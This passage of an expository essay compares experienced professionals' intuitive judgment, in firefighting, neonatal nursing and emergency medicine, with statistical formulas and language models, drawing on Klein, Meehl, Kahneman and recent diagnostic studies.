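In a routine case she may skip the imagining, because recognising the situation tells her what to do. Imagining matters more when something about the case is unusual. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign. The standard harness fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, and realised that this would endanger both her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, which had the same problems, and tried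 to think of a new way to use it, but found none simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind, and ordered it brought out. He had gone through four options in under a minute without comparing any two of them.

Expectations let the operator check whether she has recognised the right type of situation. If a hose is reaching the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. A commander at a plastics factory saw no change and concluded that the fire was burning further inside. In another case, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed the apparent source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He didn't understand what was happening and ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because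 the real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that other researchers have since found the same way of deciding among military commanders, system designers and managers of offshore oil installations. The model is Klein's own, but his co-author, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had spent much of his career demonstrating the errors of intuition.

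### Good enough

The model differs from optimisation at almost every step:

| | Optimisation | Recognition-primed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Where options come from | A set of possible actions defined before the search | Memory, one at a time, with the most typical first |
| How to judge an option | Its score on a scale that all the options share | Whether it seems likely to work in this situation |
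| How to allow for consequences | Probabilities and costs for each outcome | Imagining what would happen |
| When to stop | When no permitted option could score higher | At the first option that is good enough |
| If time runs out halfway | There may be no answer yet | There is usually an action ready |

Stopping at the first acceptable option is called satisficing, a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. He introduced the idea in the 1950s to criticise economists who assumed that people find the best option available. Klein and colleagues point out that he did not explain how people can be confident of finding a workable option without first generating a long list. They answer that experience makes the first idea a good one. Kahneman and Klein describe chess studies that are consistent with this, in which grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre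 players often never considered the best ones.

Whether satisficing is sensible depends on how much delay reduces the chance of success. Suppose a commander's first workable plan has an 80% chance of saving the people in a building if the crew starts now. He could find a plan with a 90% chance now by comparing five, but the comparison would take another 80 seconds. If the chance of success drops by 4 percentage points every 20 seconds, the better plan has only a 74% chance by the time he chooses it, and he should have used his first plan. In a slower fire, where the chance drops by 2 points every 20 seconds, the better plan still has an 82% chance and the comparison was worth making. Satisficing makes much less sense for a computer that can score thousands of plans in a second, provided that someone has told it which plans are possible and what is happening inside the building.

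Satisficing can also fail when the operator sets too low a standard or overlooks an option. The belt in the overpass rescue was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was so slender that she slipped through it. A second crew had raised a ladder below and caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because fire crews no longer treated rope as a main rescue tool. An exhaustive search of the truck's equipment would have included the rope, but someone would still have had to predict how well each item would hold her.

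Klein and colleagues suggested that software which gives an Army commander a list of options would go unused or make his decisions worse under time pressure, while software that helps him understand the situation would improve them. This was a hypothesis that their interviews didn't test.

### Cues that nurses could not name

Fire officers could usually say which cues they had noticed, at least when pressed. Nurses in neonatal intensive care found this harder. In a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, 22 experienced nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports that the nurses had an average of 13 years' experience. According to Kahneman and Klein, they could not at first describe how they knew.

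The researchers then asked the nurses about particular babies instead of infection in general, and went through each case in detail. This produced a range of cues and patterns, some not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on her general training could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and researchers turned them into a training programme for new staff.

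A related study shows what this sort of interview can recover. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel, mostly in very small babies. It kills between 20% and 40% of those who get it. The early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system, and nursing textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses' accounts were more useful, and Militello condensed them into three rules:

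- After one or two early signs from the gut, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool, the nurse begins to suspect the disease and looks for more.
- If at least two of these signs appear along with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, she will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that staff can stop the baby's feeds.
- After any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, she gets a doctor immediately.

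A hospital could print these rules on a chart next to the ward score, but some of what the nurses do would be harder to write down. When a reading looks wrong, an experienced nurse searches the baby's records for a harmless explanation, so the same reading may worry her in one baby and not in another. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of studies that used this interview method, found that nurses watch for patterns of subtle cues over time and constantly compare a patient's current state with an earlier one. Militello's list of signs also includes "look of the baby", from which a new nurse would learn that appearance matters but not what to look for.

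Simon explained hunches of this kind by defining intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. The definition came from research on chess masters, who by one estimate know between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns and need about ten years of serious play to learn them. On this account, the nurse has seen a similar baby before and recalls the conclusion without the steps that lead to it. Her hunch is no more mysterious than recognising a friend in a crowd, which most people can do without being able to describe the friend's face.

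If that is all intuition is, a machine could in principle learn it. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon went further and argued that psychologists already knew enough about how people solve problems to write programs that closely simulate it step by step, using selective search and recognition of familiar cues. His examples included programs for textbook physics problems and medical diagnosis, so they don't show that a program could command a fire crew. A program also needs the right experience to learn from. The commander at the plastics factory could tell that the roof was dangerously spongy. Klein and colleagues write that nobody can describe this feeling, that every roof can feel spongy to a beginner, and that people learn the difference only by walking on both dangerously spongy roofs and safe ones. A machine would need a way to feel roofs and a record of which ones were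 about to give way.

### Thresholds and weighted sums

Unrecorded cues are one obstacle to copying human judgment. Another is that people may combine even fully recorded facts in a way the modeller hasn't allowed for. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. The participants weren't doctors and faced no emergency, so their answers are evidence about how people weigh facts, but not much evidence about expertise.

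Each participant chose between two invented patients three times and explained the choices. The descriptions included how many years of life each patient would gain, how long they had been waiting and how many dependants they had. Researchers who model such choices often assume a weighted sum, in which each fact is multiplied by a fixed weight and the patient with the higher total gets the kidney. Half of the participants departed from this, for example by using thresholds. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, after the interviewers told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did.

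Two hypothetical patients would gain the same number of years from a transplant. The weighted sum gives 1 point for each year of waiting and 2 for each dependant. The threshold rule depends only on whether a patient has any dependants and whether they have waited at least five years.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Years waiting | 4 | 6 |
| Dependants | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 4 + 6 = **10** | 6 + 2 = **8** |
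| Any dependants? | Yes | Yes |
| Waited five years? | No | **Yes** |

Ana gets the kidney under the weighted sum, and Ben gets it under the threshold rule. A modeller who saw someone choose Ben might try to fix the weighted sum by changing its weights. If a year of waiting is worth w and a dependant is worth d, Ben scores higher when 6w + d > 4w + 3d, which simplifies to w > d.

Now suppose the same person has to choose between Carla, who has waited one year and has one child, and Dev, who has waited four years and has no dependants. Neither has reached five years, so the threshold rule picks Carla because of her child. The weighted sum picks her only if w + d > 4w, or d > 3w. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so the weighted sum can't reproduce the threshold rule, however much data we collect from this person.

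A different formula would work if it replaced the two numbers with the two yes-or-no questions and gave each answer a weight. The ward score already does something similar, since a pulse of 88 earns no points and a pulse of 91 earns one. A formula can therefore fail to match people who use thresholds because the modeller chose the wrong one, not because no formula could copy them. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise several research teams for modelling people with weighted sums without testing whether people decide that way.

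Other parts of the interviews would be harder to model. Some participants thought dependants mattered only if they were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another. Four of the 20 changed their minds about what was relevant while they were talking, and six were unsure of their judgments. But the interviews also partly support the modellers. Four participants added up points when a choice was difficult, and when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many said that weighting the facts was closest to their own. They could say which facts weighed more, but not exactly how much more.

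A threshold may also be unwise. Under the rule above, a patient who has waited four years and eleven months gets no credit for the wait. The participants who began counting waiting time at five years had a medical reason, but at least one other person may have ignored some facts mainly to make a painful choice simpler. A model that copied all of these thresholds would copy people's shortcuts as well as their values.

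### When recognition fails

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with some of the most advanced technology in the navy, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahneman and Klein call this a catastrophic failure in expert decision making. The navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The next year, 30 researchers who had studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others met to compare their findings. The field of naturalistic decision making, which is best known for its admiration of experts, came out of that meeting.

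The recognition-primed model suggests one way skilled people can go badly wrong. If an operator mistakes one type of situation for another, her expectations, goals and first action will all come from the wrong type. Imagining the action or comparing it with others may not expose the error, because she judges every action using the same mistaken view of the situation. A commander who wrongly believes a building is empty can rank every plan correctly on that assumption and still leave people inside. An optimised decision has the same weakness when its model of the situation is wrong.

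Some of the fire officers came close to this. One went to an apartment building expecting a rubbish fire in the basement. He saw no smoke at the front and didn't consider an evacuation. In the basement he found flames going up the laundry chute, decided that he could still contain them, and sent a hose to the second floor. By then the fire had passed the third floor. He called for more crews to search for the residents only when he saw smoke coming from under the roof. He corrected his assessment each time he saw new cues, but by then the fire had spread further.

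Commanders can also discount evidence from other people. At the plastics factory, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of control in a section that the commander couldn't see from the ground. The commander didn't know him well and seemed to give the report little weight, so the captain climbed down and repeated it in person. Klein and colleagues also note that fire commanders tend to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up on saving the building.

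### What interviews can establish

Most of this evidence comes from people's memories. About a third of the fire incidents had happened within three months of the interview, but another third were more than three years old. Psychologists had also shown in laboratory experiments that people can be unaware of what influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers to relive particular moments instead of speculating about their motives, and that officers firmly denied having considered the alternatives that interviewers put to them. That is a good answer to the worry that the officers were just being agreeable, and the interviews are evidence against deliberate comparison. But officers may still have compared options without noticing, using something like a weighted sum.

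The researchers also had to interpret what they heard. Analysing one fire took between three and seven hours, and Klein's team did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. Militello checked this for part of her material. Agreement between two raters was 0.81 for the cues that nurses mentioned but only 0.50 for the actions the nurses took, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

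Choosing the experts is also difficult. Researchers in this field usually identify them by their colleagues' opinions. Kahneman and Klein cite firefighters who say that a fire wouldn't have spread so far if a different captain had been there. This is reasonable when colleagues can see the results, but a captain can also earn a good reputation from easy fires. Confidence built on experience is reliable only where the work is regular enough to learn from. Militello's 14 experts had worked in neonatal intensive care for at least five years and were recommended by their managers. To her surprise, they assessed babies in much the same way as five nurses who had worked there for only one to three years. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the skill. Five nurses may also have been too few to reveal a difference, or seniority and a manager's recommendation may be weak guides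 to who assesses babies well.

Relying on remembered successes is the most serious problem in judging how accurate the experts are. Klein and colleagues didn't study whether the commanders' decisions were correct, and they presented their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Militello first asked each nurse for a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, then for false alarms and missed cases. That is better practice, but a nurse's memorable cases still aren't a count of all her patients. Suppose a nurse looks after 1,000 babies, of whom 20 develop an infection. She suspects infection in 100 of them, including 18 of the 20. She has caught 90% of the infections and could tell an interviewer 18 true stories about spotting one early, but 82 of her 100 suspicions were wrong. A second nurse who caught the same 18 with only 10 false alarms could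 tell the same stories.

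## How accurate each has proved

To find out how often experienced people are right, researchers have to record what the person and the formula each predicted for a full set of cases, then compare both with what happened. The sociologist Ernest Burgess did this in 1928 with 3,000 offenders on parole from three Illinois prisons. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every one.

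In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this sort. In one of them, hospital staff rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 items before electroshock treatment, and a formula added up the weighted ratings. The formula correctly predicted 90% of the full remissions, while the psychiatrists predicted 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the items were vague impressions much like the psychiatrists' own, and somebody had chosen the weights based on their reading of earlier studies.

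In another study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after reading a thick file on each student and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. The formula was at least as accurate as human judgment in all but one of the studies Meehl collected, and that one should have counted as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

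### The 136 studies

The best-known count came much later. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Kahneman and Klein give the tally as follows:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 63 |
| No clear difference | 65 |
| Human clearly more accurate | 8 |

"Clearly" here means a difference such as roughly 60% of predictions correct versus 50%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl published an earlier count from the same project, with figures of 64, 64 and 8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

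The people in these studies included psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees. They predicted things like diagnoses, treatment results, violence and success in training. Some of the formulas were sophisticated, while others just split people at a fixed point on a single measurement. In most of the studies the human had all the information the formula had, plus more, and the formula never had more than the human. This makes the result harder to dismiss, because the extra information should, if anything, have helped the humans.

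The researchers also required both methods to predict outcomes for the same people, so they excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to answer but the formula could not. That is fair as a test of forecasting, but it doesn't measure the value of waiting for more information. A doctor who says "I don't know yet, let's repeat the blood test" may be making a good decision. The researchers also excluded forecasts of non-human events such as the weather, so the project provides no evidence on how well either method predicts the spread of a fire.

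The formula did at least as well as the human in 128 of the 136 studies (94%), which is the figure people often quote. The human did at least as well as the formula in 73 (54%). Both counts include ties, which Grove and Meehl would give to the formula because it usually costs less to run. That seems reasonable for a clinic that processes thousands of similar forms, but less so for a small unit that would have to build and maintain the formula itself.

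The tally also depends on the method of analysis. Grove and colleagues report that formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. The famous counts in the table, 63 and 8, are 46% and 6% of studies, near the end of the range that most favours formulas. Even at the other end, formulas did substantially better about twice as often as clinicians.

Grove and Meehl looked for a type of work that people do better than the formula, but the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. They suspect that a mixture of chance and the clinicians' extra information explains them. Experience and training made little difference to how people did against the formula, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

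### Hiring and admissions

The advantage of formulas isn't limited to clinics. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students in 2013. Each study compared a formula with experts who combined test scores, interviews and other evidence in their heads. The figures below are correlations with what happened later, where 0 means the prediction was useless and 1 means it was perfect:

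| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large, even though many of these experts knew the job and the organisation well. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three in ten applicants and combines the evidence by judgment loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the tests could have brought.

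Some of the other gaps are less certain. A formula fitted to one group of people usually does a bit worse on the next, because it partly reflects chance patterns in the first group. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. In one study of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later academic results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. With so few students, that difference could be luck, but it shows that people sometimes predict better than a formula.

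### Why formulas win

A large part of the explanation is noise, or unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) cites a study of asylum judges in one city, where applicants had an 88% chance of success before one judge and 5% before another. People are also inconsistent with themselves. Doctors often reach a different conclusion when they look at the same case again.

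Noise lowers accuracy even when a person's judgments are right on average. Suppose a nurse sees 100 patients and should call a doctor for anyone whose true risk score is 5 or more. Her estimate of each patient's risk is 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high, each a third of the time, depending on how tired she is and whom she saw just before.

| True risk | Patients | Her impression | Wrong decisions |
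|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0, 2 or 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 2, 4 or 6 | 10 needless calls |
| 6 | 18 | 4, 6 or 8 | 6 missed patients |
| 8 | 12 | 6, 8 or 10 | 0 |

She makes 16 wrong decisions, although her average error is zero and she fully understands what makes a patient risky. A formula that only applied her understanding consistently would make none.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg compared clinical psychologists with statistical models of their own judgment. He used existing judgments from 29 psychologists who had tried to tell which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic, based on each patient's 11 scores from a personality test. He used regression to estimate how much weight each psychologist gave to each score, then compared each psychologist's judgments with the model's on new cases.

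The models were almost always more accurate than the psychologists they were based on, even though each model learned only from one psychologist's answers and never from the correct diagnoses of psychosis. Each model applied the psychologist's own policy without his inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein consider this inconsistency, or noise, the only plausible explanation for the difference in accuracy, and they cite a later review of many such studies that found the same effect.

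The equation behind this research separates noise from ignorance. In simplified notation, a judge's accuracy is

accuracy = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

R measures how well the best weighted sum of the available facts predicts the outcome. G measures how closely the judge's usual weighting agrees with that sum, and S measures how consistently the judge applies the usual weighting. C measures whether the judge's departures from the usual weighting help predict what the best sum misses. Each can be at most 1.

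If R is 0.6, G is 0.9, S is 0.7 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so S becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.54. The best formula reaches 0.60. Poor weighting therefore accounts for only 0.06 of this judge's shortfall, while inconsistency accounts for 0.16.

Inconsistency is sometimes justified. A nurse who ignores the usual signs because she thinks this patient is an exception will look inconsistent, but she may be right. C measures whether such departures tend to be right. With the numbers above, the judge would be more accurate than the model of herself if C were above roughly 0.28, and more accurate than the best formula if it were above roughly 0.39. Kuncel and colleagues report that in practice C is usually zero or very small, so most of people's departures from their own rule are mistakes, at least in the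 kinds of judgment studied this way.

### Rough weights are often enough

If consistency matters this much, the exact weights may matter little, as Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights a statistician chose to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. An improper one gets its weights some other way, such as from intuition or by weighting every fact equally. Dawes found that improper models also tend to predict better than experts, and he discussed a case in which equal weights helped decide which bullet the Denver police should use.

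An example with two facts about each patient shows why. Suppose the facts are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The best formula counts the first fact twice as heavily as the second, while a simpler formula counts them equally. The two totals still have a correlation of 0.98, so a patient who scores high on one will nearly always score high on the other. If the best formula has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the simpler one has a correlation of 0.49.

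Equal weights work only if the designer chooses relevant facts and knows whether each one is good or bad news. The facts also have to be on comparable scales, since otherwise a blood pressure of 108 will far outweigh a temperature of 37.9. Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores didn't do as well as properly weighted ones. Still, Dawes's result removes one common excuse for not using a formula, that there aren't enough past cases to work out the weights. A committee can choose sensible weights, which is partly how the ward score came about.

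### Can noise be useful?

Algorithms have their own characteristic fault, which is bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction. A biased formula repeats the same mistake in every case. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied asked whether noise could then do some good by weakening bad advice. They built a simulation in which four officers wander among 1,000 people and decide whom to detain. An officer starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that a person is guilty, receives advice, and detains the person if the revised belief is at least 0.5. The rule is

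revised belief = (starting belief)^b + noise

The advice is neutral when b is 1, biased towards detaining people when b is below 1, and biased towards releasing them when b is above 1. Advice from an algorithm has no noise, while advice from a human colleague includes random noise of up to 0.5 in either direction.

An officer who starts with a belief in guilt of 0.1 is fairly sure that the person is innocent. Strongly biased advice from an algorithm (b = 0.25) raises that belief to 0.56, so he makes the arrest every time. If the same advice comes from a noisy colleague, and every amount of noise in the range is equally likely, he makes the arrest only 56% of the time. When starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the biased algorithm leads to detention in 94% of encounters and the biased colleague in 80%, whereas neutral advice would lead to 50%. In the simulations, too, noise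 moves the results part of the way back towards those of neutral advice.

The noise didn't make the total number of detentions less predictable from run to run, because the officers' individual errors largely cancelled out over many encounters. But a noisy officer could still detain someone by mistake.

It's also doubtful that noise makes the decisions more accurate. In the simulation, 90% of the people are guilty, but changing that share doesn't alter how many the officers detain, so their beliefs carry no information about guilt. Suppose each of the 1,000 people meets an officer once. With the figures above, replacing the biased algorithm with the biased colleague cuts wrongful detentions, the error that the bias was causing, from 94 to 80. But the added noise also raises the number of guilty people who go free from 56 to 180. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied say that their model is about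 behaviour, not correct prediction.

The fair conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. If advice is strongly biased in one direction, and errors in that direction matter most, a decision maker is safer when the advice influences him less. Noise will reduce that influence, but so would correcting the bias or telling him how unreliable the advice is, and neither requires anyone to make random mistakes.

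### When to trust an expert

The poor record of clinical prediction doesn't explain the skill of a fire commander who got his crew out before the floor collapsed. Kahneman and Klein wrote their joint article to work out how both could be real. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, an intuition deserves trust when the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

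The first condition is that the environment has high validity, meaning that the cues a person can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. A building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, and so does a baby with an infection. A trader has very few cues to a share's future price, since any public information that could predict it would already have changed the current price. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good player can learn which bets are favourable even though she will lose many of them.

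The second condition is a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Bad feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease himself.

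A surgical ward has a milder form of this problem. If a nurse gets a patient into intensive care and the patient recovers, nobody finds out whether the patient would have collapsed on the ward, though the nurse may count the transfer as a success. She gets much clearer feedback from the patients she decides not to worry about, provided somebody tells her what happened to them after her shift.

Professionals can also be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, who found good performance among test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and admissions officers. Nurses and doctors were on both lists, and they may not know which of their tasks they are skilled at. A nurse who is excellent at spotting a patient in immediate trouble has had far less chance to learn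 to predict which patients will be alive in a year.

People's confidence doesn't show where their judgment stops being reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he had come to know each one and could tell how they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain when making them. People tend to feel sure when the evidence fits into a neat story, even if it is thin or repetitive. It would therefore be better to ask the frightened nurse how many patients like this one she has seen, and how often she found out what became of them, than to ask how sure she is.

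Kahneman and Klein also say when algorithms should do significantly better than people. There are two such situations, and they are nearly opposites:

- **Validity is very low.** The cues are so weak that people can't pick them out or use them consistently, while a statistical method can do both. Loan defaults are their example. The algorithm will often be wrong too, just less often.
- **Validity is very high.** The right answer is nearly always obvious, so almost the only way to fail is to stop paying attention. Automatic trains at airports are in this group.

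Most of the tasks in the 136 studies were noisy or complicated, the conditions in which people's judgment is weakest. Kahneman and Klein point out that such studies haven't shown experts missing a strong cue that a formula used. The results are still relevant to hospitals, though. Kahneman and Klein class medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, but their list of the formulas' biggest wins includes throat infections and disorders of the gut. "Medicine" is probably too broad a category for this question, and each judgment needs to be checked separately.

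Building an algorithm is only worthwhile under certain conditions, and they list five:

1. The designers are confident that they have the right list of variables.
2. There is a reliable and measurable outcome to predict.
3. There is a body of similar past cases.
4. The benefit justifies the cost.
5. Conditions are unlikely to change in a way that makes the algorithm obsolete.

A ward score meets these conditions fairly well. The oil fire at the pumping station would have failed at least the third. But local experts may also fail when a situation is too new for a formula, as they did with that fire.

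### Testing for heart attacks

Most of the older studies asked people to predict something from a file. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, used a more demanding test. It drew on records from emergency departments in the United States to examine how doctors working under pressure decided whether to test patients for a heart attack, and what happened to those patients. The tests are expensive and carry some risk, but missing a heart attack can be fatal.

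They trained a model to predict, from what the hospital already knew about each patient, how likely a test was to find a blockage that needed treatment. They compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. Doctors tested many patients whom the model put at low risk, and those tests seldom led to anything useful. Doctors also sent home untested patients whom the model put at high risk, some of whom later had a heart attack or died.

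Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked the second finding by comparing shifts, because nobody knows what a test would have shown in an untested patient, and the doctor may have seen something reassuring that wasn't recorded. Some shifts test more patients than others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of luck. High-risk patients who arrived on shifts that tested more were less likely to die, while low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests. If the doctors had been right not to test those high-risk patients, more testing shouldn't have helped them.

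The errors also followed a pattern, so they were not only noise. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms that look like a typical heart attack, especially chest pain, and seemed to use a simpler picture of risk than the data supported. A model of these doctors' judgments, like Goldberg's, would have repeated their mistakes. Kahneman and Klein would also predict poor judgment in this setting, because emergency doctors rarely hear what happened to a patient they sent home.

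The finding also weakens the case for the popular remedy of paying for fewer tests. Because doctors were testing the wrong people, and not just testing too much, a general cut would also stop some of the tests that save lives. The study shows that the records could support better choices. It didn't give doctors the model and observe what they did, so it doesn't show that a busy department would make those choices.

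### Language models against physicians

All the formulas discussed so far need someone to choose the inputs first. Language models can read the notes as written, and recent studies have compared them directly with physicians. The headline results have been very strong, but how to interpret them depends heavily on the details of the comparisons.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested language models and practising physicians on 304 difficult published cases. Each started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and finally named a diagnosis. The best system, which organised a language model into several roles that checked one another, diagnosed about 85% of the cases correctly, while the physicians averaged about 20%.

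That gap is weaker evidence about ordinary medicine than it seems. The study was a fair test of solving puzzles alone, but doctors rarely do that. The physicians were generalists working without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, whereas in a hospital a generalist with a baffling patient calls a specialist. The cases came from a journal that publishes them because they are hard and unusual, so they included no patients with a cold or with nothing wrong. A second language model answered questions about the cases, and sometimes made up plausible test results when the published case didn't include them.

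In 2025, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues added an emergency department study, which came closer to operations, to their preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The study used the records of fewer than 80 real patients from a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model, and two senior physicians each suggested diagnoses at three points: when the patient arrived, after an emergency doctor had seen them, and on admission to the hospital. Other physicians then marked the answers without knowing which were the model's.

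When patients arrived and the least information was available, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of them, and the two physicians did so for about half. The gap narrowed as more information came in. This is much better evidence than the puzzles, because the patients were not chosen for being unusual and the notes were as messy as notes usually are. It also counts against the idea that machines need complete information while people can manage with little.

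The sample was small, though, and came from one hospital. The physicians in the comparison were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors, and like the model they had only the text. They all depended on a nurse or doctor who had already looked at the patient, decided what to ask and written down the findings. This matters for the woman on the surgical ward, because if nobody writes that her feet are cold, neither the model nor the two physicians reading her file can use that fact. Much like Meehl's, the study compared ways of combining evidence that somebody else had gathered.

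Besides naming the disease, an emergency doctor has to decide who can wait, what to rule out first and whether to start treatment before the diagnosis is clear. A list that includes the right diagnosis doesn't settle those decisions, and the study didn't measure whether patients would have done better.

These scores are already out of date, because OpenAI has replaced o1 several times. There is no reason to think two-thirds is the limit, and newer models may well widen the gap on written cases. They would still need a different kind of trial, in which staff receive the model's advice while treating patients, and researchers compare deaths, delays and needless tests with and without that advice.

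## Context: what the operator knows and the model does not

The language model and the two physicians in the Boston study had only the notes, but a nurse on a ward usually knows more than the score includes. She can feel the patient's feet, she knows the surgeons switched painkillers last week, and she has noticed that the patient has gone quiet, though nobody asked her to look for that. People who defend human judgment call all of this context, but the word covers three different problems, and more data would solve only some of them.

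### Three meanings of context

Sometimes a fact is missing from the data. The ward score, for example, has no box for cold feet, so adding more patients to the records would add no information about cold feet. Adding the box would help if nurses filled it in reliably and enough patients had cold feet for a pattern to show.

Sometimes conditions change after a model's data is collected. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising too many false alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the following year. Covid had changed who was in the hospital, and a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as strongly as it had in the older records. More old records would only have reinforced a pattern that no longer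 held. New records would fix this, but they take time to accumulate, while a doctor who knows about the virus can give a fever less weight from the first day.

Experience also goes out of date. A nurse with twenty years on the wards learned most of what she knows from earlier patients, so her hunches may lag behind the change just as the model does, but she has the advantage that somebody can explain the change to her.

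A model can also cause the change. If the ward score works, patients with high scores get treatment early and fewer of them die. A statistician who later refits the score to these patients' records may conclude that high readings have become less dangerous and assign them fewer points, even though those points prompted the treatment that saved people. Researchers call this performative prediction, and collecting more records of the same kind does not fix it.

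The hardest problem is knowing which facts are relevant. The fire officer who ordered his crew out before the floor collapsed was reacting partly to how quiet the house was. An incident form could include a box for quiet, but no form could cover everything an officer might notice. Analysts can use data to test whether a fact matters, but only after somebody has thought to record it.

Even a very long list of facts about a family may not be enough to predict what will happen to it. The blog Conversable Economist, summarising an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on detailed information about thousands of families. Researchers had collected the information when a child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and 160 teams tried to predict how the child and the family would be doing when the child was 15. No team predicted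 well, and for events such as a parent losing a job they did only slightly better than guessing. The questionnaires may have missed the decisive facts, or the decisive events may not have happened yet when the child was nine, in which case no social worker could have known about them either.

### The broken leg

Meehl strongly favoured formulas in his 1954 review, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. In a 1957 essay, he imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the sociologist's sample of several hundred people had one.

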